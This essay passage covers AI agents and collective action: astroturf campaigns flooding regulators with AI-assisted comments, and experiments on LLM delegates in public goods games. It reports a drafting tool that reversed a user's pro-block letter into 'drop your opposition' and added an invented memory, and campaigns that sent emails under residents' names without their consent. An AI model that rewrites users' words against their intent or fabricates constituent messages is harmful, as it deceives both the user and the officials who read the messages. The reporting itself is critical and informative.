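Wealthy people may have agents that bargain better than everyone else's. Krier expects good agents to become cheap, and points out that a billionaire's phone is no more powerful than an ordinary person's. In the meantime, he suggests that governments or charities give everyone an allowance of computing power or provide basic agents, much as public defenders represent people who cannot afford a lawyer. He would also settle some questions, such as the character of a neighbourhood, by equal votes rather than by willingness to pay.

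Extra agents can add much more to what a person can do than extra phones, so the phone is a poor comparison. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between having an agent at all, having a good one and having many, and compares using many agents in parallel to directing a workforce. Agents may also negotiate directly with one another, so the owner of a weaker agent could lose a little in every deal. Giving everyone a basic agent would help the people who had none, but it would do much less to reduce inequality in the quality and number of agents people have.

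People with few agents can take some reassurance from evidence, cited by Sharp and colleagues, that adding agents brings sharply diminishing returns when the agents are very alike. If a dominant actor has to rent more than twice as many agents to get twice as much done, his cost elasticity, α, stays above 1, and the million people keep some of their advantage. But groups of varied agents can do better, and a rich owner can more easily afford the variety.

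Even equally capable agents on both sides would not be enough, because in Esteban and Ray's model each side's odds of winning stay the same when costs fall by the same proportion for both.

### What a letter is worth when it costs nothing

One reader of Krier's essay objected that some transaction costs are useful because they show what people really want. For example, employers could once tell how much an applicant wanted a job from the effort put into the cover letter, but AI now lets applicants send hundreds of tailored letters.

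Letters to officials have the same problem. Suppose that 100 people in a district care enough about a proposed rule to spend an evening writing to their representative, and another 2,000 mildly agree with them. If people have to write their own letters, the representative receives 100 and learns that these people feel strongly. If agents do the writing, he may receive 2,100 letters that sound equally heartfelt. He knows more about how many people agree but less about how much they care. Once he suspects that a lobbyist could have produced all the letters, he may learn nothing from them.

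In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to some 7,000 American state legislators, as they describe in *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* (2023). People wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, a language model far weaker than today's, wrote the rest. Legislators replied to about 17% of the human emails and 15% of the AI ones. The small difference suggests that most legislators could not tell which emails AI had written, though a reply doesn't mean that an email changed anyone's vote.

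### Who paid for the letters

In June 2025, Southern California's air pollution board rejected rules that would have put fees on gas furnaces and water heaters to encourage people to buy electric ones. The board usually receives only a handful of comments, but it had received more than 20,000 emails opposing these rules. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026), the emails came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for grassroots campaigns.

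The agency's staff asked a small sample of the supposed senders whether they had sent the emails. Five replied, and three knew nothing about them. CiviClick's chief executive suggested that they had forgotten. He also said that AI had not written the campaign's letters, and that the company had contacted more than half a million people to obtain them. Five replies are too few to show how many emails were false, and it is not certain that AI wrote any. People inside the agency thought the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. But Matt Klink, the consultant who ran the campaign, says almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, so the board might have rejected the rules anyway.

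Klink did not say who had paid. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra. Sempra owns the local gas utility, which opposed the rules. This gave Sempra a motive to pay for the emails but does not establish that it did. Campaigners asked prosecutors to investigate possible fraud, but Canary Media reported in March 2026 that no formal investigation had begun.

The funding is easier to trace in the San Francisco Bay Area, where regulators were considering a rule to replace old gas water heaters with electric heat pumps. At least 85 letters of concern came from a software company that uses AI and had been paid by the Bay Area Council, a business group. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports that Chevron, a council member, gave the group about $150,000 during the quarter in which it campaigned against the rule. Neither organisation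 answered her questions about what the money was for. *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026), a Los Angeles Times opinion article, reports that ten residents said they had not sent the emails that carried their names. The agency's staff recommended delaying the rule by a year.

A campaign can also recruit real people and change what they say. In August 2026, a group called Neighbors for Strong Communities offered to help Californians write to their attorney general, who was suing to stop Paramount from taking over Warner Bros. Discovery. The Contrarian's *I Typed ‘Block the Merger.’ AI Revised it to ‘Drop Your Opposition.’* describes one person's attempt to use it. The writer typed a message thanking the attorney general for working to block the merger, and received an AI draft that urged him to drop his opposition and included an invented memory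 of being out of work. Senders could review the draft first, so a careful one would have noticed the changes. The group's co-founder says the campaign is independent of Paramount, but he would not say who pays for it.

Lobbyists were faking public opinion before they had modern AI. In 2017, nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on an American proposal to repeal internet rules were fake, and The Contrarian attributes a campaign of this kind to the broadband industry. AI can word each comment differently, so officials can no longer spot a campaign by its identical sentences.

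*Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which real supporters post AI-written messages, adapted to their own style, under their own names. Kunst and colleagues call this *cyborg propaganda*, and ask whether it gives ordinary people something like a union or makes them proxies for whoever runs the campaign. The same question applies to Krier's coalitions, and the answer would depend on whether members can see who is directing them and can refuse. Kunst and colleagues want campaign organisers to face disclosure rules like those for political action committees, which would at least show who was paying.

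In the 2025 and 2026 campaigns, the known or suspected backers are businesses with a lot at stake, as Olson would expect. Reporters look harder for hidden corporate money than for citizens using AI to write honest letters, so these cases are not a fair sample. But they show that a small group can use inexpensive messages to pass itself off as a large one.

Officials could respond by giving less weight to the number of comments. Marcum and Paine, who both had to answer public comments when they worked for the federal government, note in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that American law does not require federal agencies to consider how many comments they receive, and that high totals can obscure the few comments with useful information. An agency that judged comments only by their content would have little reason to fear 20,000 copies of the same argument. But the public would lose the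 advantage of its numbers, while a gas company could still pay engineers and lawyers to find new arguments.

AI agents may help the public more by producing good arguments than by organising mass letters, because one person can submit a good argument on everyone's behalf. Suppose an agent could produce a sound technical analysis of the factory's emissions for $5, and that submitting it would raise the chance of stopping them by two percentage points. A resident with $300 at stake would gain $6 on average, so he would pay for it even if the other 9,999 residents did nothing.

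## Do people and AI delegates contribute less in larger groups?

Most defences are too expensive for one resident to buy alone, and need contributions that cost each giver more than he gets back. Economists measure people's willingness to make such contributions with an experiment called the public goods game, and researchers have begun to run it with AI systems as players.

### One round of the game

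Four players each receive 50 cents and decide how much to put into a common account. For every cent in the account, each player receives 0.3 cents, including anyone who put in nothing. If all four give everything, the account holds 200 cents and each player ends up with 60. If nobody gives, each keeps 50. If one player gives nothing while the other three give everything, that player keeps 50 cents and receives 45 from the account, for a total of 95, while the others end up with 45 each.

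In this game, a player who gives a cent gets 0.3 cents back, so the own return is 0.3. As long as the own return is below 1, a selfish player earns the most by giving nothing, whatever the others do. But the group receives 1.2 cents for each cent given, so all players are better off if they all give than if none do.

If the group grows to 100 players and the own return stays at 0.3, each cent contributed gives the group 30 cents, and each player would end up with $15 if everyone gave everything. If the group's total stays at 1.2 cents, the own return falls to 0.012. Olson expected large groups to fail partly because each member gets a smaller share of the gain, so an experiment has to separate that effect from the effect of group size itself.

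Which comparison suits resistance to a dominant actor depends on whether a defence costs more when it protects more people, a question Oliver and Marwell raised. If it does, a contributor's own return falls as the group grows. Otherwise the return stays the same, though in the $100 million campaign it is already only a thousandth of a cent per dollar.

### What students did in groups of 4 to 100

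In *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, Isaac and Walker (1988) compared groups of four with groups of ten. The larger groups contributed less when each member's return from the public good was lower, but group size alone made no significant difference.

Because ten people is still a small group, Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, ran 87 experiments with 1,908 participants in groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. Most participants were economics students who logged on to a computer every few days for ten rounds and could earn up to three extra points on a course grade out of 100.

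When contributors got back 0.30 of each unit they gave, the groups of 40 and 100 gave more than the groups of 4 and 10. When they got back 0.75, group size made no clear difference. Neither result supports the idea that larger group size alone reduces giving.

Absent students complicate the comparison, because Isaac and colleagues counted anyone who missed a round as giving nothing. In groups of 100, about 35% to 45% of the students missed each of the later rounds, while the group as a whole gave 30% to 40% of its money. If 40% were absent and the group gave 35%, those who took part gave about 58% of their money. In groups of four with an own return of 0.30, as many as 60% were absent in the later rounds, so absences explain part of the small groups' lower giving. Some students may have stayed away because they did not want to contribute, but others probably forgot.

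Three more groups of 40 played for cash in a single session, with students at two universities linked by computer. They gave even more than the groups that played for grades, so neither absence nor the use of grades as a reward can fully explain why the large groups gave so much.

However, when Isaac and colleagues cut the own return to 0.03 in groups of 40, giving fell to roughly the low level of groups of four with an own return of 0.30. In both cases, the group received a total of only 1.2 cents for each cent given.

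Giving also declined over the rounds, but more slowly when people expected a longer game. Two groups of ten who knew they would play 40 rounds gave 57.5% at first and 6.8% at the end. A group playing 60 rounds went from 51% to 19.2%. Isaac and colleagues suggest that players give partly to encourage others to give later, which makes less sense as the end approaches. If giving fell only because people learnt from experience that free riding earns more, the number of rounds left should not have mattered. This is mildly encouraging for a long struggle against a dominant actor, but the evidence comes from only three groups, all made up of people who had played before.

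*Group size effect on cooperation in social dilemmas* (2014) found a similar effect of group size in a single round played online for ten cents. With each player's return on their own contribution held at 0.5, more people contributed in groups of 40 than in groups of four. In a related game, the N-person prisoner's dilemma, fewer people cooperated as the group grew, so the direction of the effect depends on the game.

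### Very small own returns

An own return of 0.30 is far higher than anyone could expect from a mass movement. Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2019) tested returns as low as 0.02 in *Public good provision by large groups*. They linked laboratories at four German universities so that up to 100 people could play together for cash. Each player received €1.20 in each of ten rounds. After every round, players learnt the group's average contribution but not what any other individual had given. The study had 5,160 participants, with eight groups for each combination of size and own return.

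The table shows some of the results, arranged by how much the whole group received for each euro given.

| Group size | Own return | Group's gain from €1 | Share given, all rounds | Share given, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.06 | €1.20 | 12.0% | 4.5% |
| 60 | 0.02 | €1.20 | 11.1% | 2.8% |
| 8 | 0.25 | €2.00 | 26.9% | 12.6% |
| 100 | 0.02 | €2.00 | 13.4% | 3.7% |
| 40 | 0.06 | €2.40 | 19.0% | 7.1% |
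| 60 | 0.04 | €2.40 | 20.2% | 7.5% |
| 30 | 0.12 | €3.60 | 25.6% | 14.8% |
| 60 | 0.06 | €3.60 | 26.0% | 10.3% |
| 100 | 0.04 | €4.00 | 22.8% | 7.7% |

Larger group size alone again did not reduce giving. When contributors' own return was two cents per euro they gave, groups of 100 gave slightly more than groups of 60. The same was true at four cents, though the evidence for that difference is weak. The own return had a much larger effect than group size. Raising it from two cents to four increased giving in groups of 100 from 13.4% to 22.8%, even though neither return gave a selfish player a reason to contribute.

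Weimann and colleagues conclude that Olson was wrong to think that large groups with a negligible own return are unlikely to provide a collective good. Their groups of 100 with an own return of 0.04 gave about as much as their groups of eight with 0.25. But this comparison favours the large groups, because each euro given was worth twice as much to the group there. When a euro was worth €2 to the group in both cases, the groups of 100 gave half as much as the groups of eight, and less than a third as much in the last round.

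Among groups of 20 to 60 players, however, those with the same total gain gave nearly the same amount, even when one group was three times as large as another and its members' own return was a third as high. These players seem to have cared about how much their money benefited the group as well as themselves.

Olson was wrong if he meant that members of large groups give nothing, or that adding members is enough to make people give less. But large groups do fall far short of what would be best for them, as he claimed, since every group in the table kept at least two-thirds of its money. The groups of eight also kept that much, and standard theory predicts no giving at any of these sizes.

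Even with groups of eight, the game also leaves out much of what Olson thought small groups had in their favour. Weimann and colleagues acknowledge that members of real small groups usually talk face to face and care what the others think of them, whereas their players were anonymous. The rules also exclude Olson's privileged group, in which one member gains enough from the collective good to pay for it alone.

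### From a hundred people to a million

Weimann and colleagues attribute the pattern to how obvious it is that everyone gains from cooperation. They measure this by subtracting 1/*N* from the own return, where *N* is the number of players. At an own return of 1/*N*, the group gets back only what it put in, so the difference shows how far the return is above break-even. The difference is 0.01 for 100 players with an own return of 0.02 and for 20 players with an own return of 0.06, and the two groups gave similar amounts.

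A rival explanation is based on the smallest share of the group that must contribute for the contributors to break even. In a group of 100, that share is half (50 contributors) when the own return is 0.02 but only a quarter (25 contributors) when it is 0.04, so giving looks less risky at the higher return.

Both explanations fit the laboratory results fairly well, the first somewhat better, but they lead to different predictions for a million people facing a dominant actor. In that case the own return exceeds 1/*N* by only nine millionths, and the best-fitting formula of Weimann and colleagues predicts that people would give about 9% of their money on average. But contributors would break even if only a tenth of the people contributed, and the formula based on that share predicts about 30%. Neither prediction deserves much trust, because both extrapolate from groups of 100 to a group 10,000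 times larger, and the gap between them shows that laboratory groups of 100 can settle little about a mass movement.

The stakes were small too. Over ten rounds, the average player in a group of 100 with an own return of 0.02 gave away about €1.60. Even someone who gave everything in every round would have lost less than €12. People who give away such small amounts may still refuse to give $100, let alone risk their jobs.

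The researchers also found the players, explained the rules, collected the money and made sure it produced the promised benefit. Real AI holders would have to trust a campaign to do this organising while a dominant actor worked against it. The experiments are therefore good evidence that many people will give up a little for a large group of strangers, but poor evidence that they would give enough to defend that group.

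### AI delegates that copy whoever earns more

AI delegates could make each decision for their owners, who would only need to say what they care about. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when many people delegate this way, using three small language models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini.

They first asked each model to describe in words a strategy for a game. Some prompts called for a "collective" attitude, using adjectives such as altruistic or prosocial, and others for a "selfish" one. The same model then turned its description into a computer program that decided in each round whether to cooperate. This produced 512 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and game, and meant that games with hundreds of players took little compute to run.

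The delegates largely followed their instructions. Willis and colleagues tested every strategy for the public goods game against every way three other players could behave over seven rounds. Claude's collective strategies contributed 68% of the time and its selfish ones 8%. The figures were 67% and 9% for GPT, and 39% and 14% for Gemini.

The researchers then simulated 512 users who could change both their model and its instruction. Each user's delegate played several 20-round games in groups of either 4 or 64. Each user compared their total payoff with that of another user chosen at random, and the better the other had done, the more likely the user was to copy their choices. A few users also changed their choices at random. The researchers ran this process 100 times, for 2,000 generations each, and averaged the results of the last 100 generations.

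They used two other games besides the public goods game. In the threshold game, everyone receives a benefit worth twice the cost of contributing, but only if at least half the group contributes. In the shared-resource game, players harvest something that grows back, such as a forest, and can ruin it by taking too much. The table shows the players' total pay on a scale from the worst possible result (0%) to the best (100%).

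| Game | Total pay, groups of 4 | Total pay, groups of 64 | Users with a collective instruction, groups of 4 | Users with a collective instruction, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Threshold | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

In the public goods game, these percentages also show how often the delegates contributed. In groups of 64 they had almost stopped.

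Imitation explains much of this. Within any group, a delegate that keeps its money earns more than one that contributes, so users who copy high earners tend to become selfish. Small groups partly offset this, because some of them consist entirely of cooperative delegates and earn a lot. If half of all users choose the collective instruction, about one in 16 groups of four will have only cooperative delegates. A group of 64 will almost always include free riders, who earn more than its cooperative members.

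Willis and colleagues did not isolate the effect of group size, because each player's return from giving also fell as groups grew. In their public goods game, each unit given was always worth two units to the whole group, so the giver got back 0.5 units in groups of four and about 0.03 in groups of 64. Human players also gave about half as much in groups of 100 as in groups of eight when each unit given was worth two units to the group at both sizes.

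Something similar happened in the other games. In the threshold game, a contribution helps only if it brings the group exactly to the threshold. If every other player has a one-half probability of contributing, the chance of this is 37.5% in a group of four and about 10% in a group of 64. A player's expected return from contributing therefore falls from 0.75 to about 0.2. In the shared-resource game, a player who holds back shares the regrowth with 63 others instead of three. The results fit Olson's claim about shrinking shares of the gain, but provide little evidence on whether group size alone would harm cooperation among AI delegates.

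The simulation also assumes that people imitate whoever earns more. Real users may stay loyal to a product, dislike switching or care about more than money, and may never learn how much a stranger's delegate earned. When Willis and colleagues fixed the mix of instructions in advance, large groups could still do well. In the shared-resource game, for example, Claude's and GPT's delegates earned a high total in groups of every size up to 256, as long as all of them had the collective instruction.

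Other simplifications may have made cooperation harder. The delegates could not talk to one another, so they could not make the agreements Krier hopes for. They saw how many others had cooperated in the last round but not who, and they could contribute only everything or nothing. The researchers also used low reasoning settings to save money, and more capable models might have found better strategies.

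### Whether better reasoning leads to free riding

There is some evidence that more capable models would cooperate less. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of the same model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens and could join either a group that let members reward or punish one another or one that did not. The prompts did not tell the models what to aim for.

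Four conventional language models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons at length before answering, gave 5.4, and o1-preview gave 9.2. In about 69% of its decisions, o1-mini free rode, meaning it contributed five tokens or fewer, whereas the conventional models never did.

Another model, o3-mini, gave more when it reasoned more, contrary to the title's claim that reasoning is to blame. It gave 9.3, 11.1 and 12.6 tokens at its low, medium and high reasoning settings. This is a better test than comparing different models, which also differ in their training. But giving more did not make o3-mini better off. At the high setting each copy earned about 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 it would have earned if everyone had free ridden, probably because the copies also punished one another more.

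All these models are old by 2026 standards, so the study is a weak guide to what current ones would do.

### Delegates that give by habit

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in a game that resembles defence against a disaster. Six players each start with 40 units and may give 0, 2 or 4 of them in each of ten rounds. If they give 120 in total, an equal share of which is 20 each, each player keeps what they have left. If they fall short, a catastrophe may destroy everything they have left.

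On average, the group does best to give nothing when the risk of catastrophe is below 50%, and to reach the target exactly when the risk is above 50%. Human groups in an earlier experiment with the same rules reached the target in half their games when the risk was 90%, and never when it was 10%.

Four of the five models gave about the same amount at every level of risk above zero. Four models also gave when there was no risk and their money could not help anyone. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 20.9 of its 40 units in this case and Grok 4.20 gave 37.4. Three models mostly answered correctly when asked separately which of two strategies would earn more, but they kept playing as before.

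Such a default could help a resistance movement. If an owner never told his delegate what to do about collective goods, the delegate might contribute a fair share anyway, and owners' inertia would then reduce free riding.

But when Huynh and colleagues told the models that only their own final payoff mattered, Claude's contribution at zero risk fell to 0.3 units and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's fell to 1.4. At a 90% risk, both still gave about 20 units. This can be in a selfish player's interest, because a player who gives 20 units is certain to keep 20 if the group succeeds, while a player who gives nothing keeps an average of four if it fails. Both models also gave about 20 units at a 10% risk, although each player would have kept an average of 36 if nobody had contributed. Only GPT-5.6 Luna raised its contribution substantially with the risk, from 7.7 units to 20.1.

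The models did respond to one another. Like the Hong Kong students, GPT-5.6 Luna did less when others did more, giving only 10.5 units when it played beside five copies of the very generous Grok. Small differences in habit could also make a group miss its target. Qwen3-235B often gave nothing in the last round, and when one copy of it joined five copies of Gemini, the group reached its target in only 11 of 30 games, while six copies of Gemini always reached it.

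Instructions do not always have the expected effect. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had pairs of agents play 10,000 games of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Multiplying every payoff by the same number changed how often the models cooperated, although it should not affect a rational player. When no payoff shown was larger than 1, all five models cooperated more after the instruction "You are selfish" than after "You are cooperative". A movement that relied on delegates to make one-cent payments would have to check that they interpreted such small sums as their owners intended.

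### Which rules and defaults help

This evidence suggests that obedient delegates mostly free ride as their owners would. A delegate with a selfish instruction gives little when giving cannot leave its owner better off, and in a group of a million it almost never can. Delegates without a stated goal often give, but they do so out of habit, regardless of the stakes, and one sentence of instruction can undo that habit.

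A cooperative default is the simplest remedy, because owners who leave the settings alone don't have to do anything. But owners who change it gain at the others' expense. In the simulation by Willis and colleagues, that advantage caused selfish instructions to spread through the large groups. The researchers suggest testing default prompts, reputation systems and communication between agents, but they have not yet done so. A supplier could forbid owners to change the default, but its product would then be less obedient, and people who wanted to free ride could buy a rival's.

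Some evidence suggests that allowing rewards and punishments encourages people and AI delegates to contribute. In the study by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, three of the four conventional models nearly always chose the group that allowed them. All three gave generously and almost never punished anyone. The researchers did not run the same game without rewards and punishments, so they cannot tell how much the option affected giving.

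The best-supported remedy is to keep groups small. In all three of Willis and colleagues' games, delegates in groups of four did much better than those in groups of 64, though some of the difference arose because delegates in the smaller groups got a higher return on their own contributions. Huynh and colleagues, who always used groups of six, found that whom people imitate also matters. When the whole population was a single group, imitation favoured the model that gave least, because a free rider always earns more than the other members. When users could also copy people from other groups, in a population of 30, imitation favoured Gemini, which gave exactly its fair share, at moderate and high risk, because a free rider whose group failed looked less successful.

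Huynh and colleagues also cite research in which prompts became selfish when individuals competed for the highest earnings, but stayed cooperative when groups competed with one another. An association of AI holders could try to reproduce these conditions by dividing its members into small groups and publishing each group's results. This would be close to Olson's federation of small branches, with delegates doing what members would otherwise do at branch meetings. The association would still have to give each branch something to gain from its own efforts, because a branch of ten people whose only reward is freedom shared by a million has almost as little reason to contribute as one person does.
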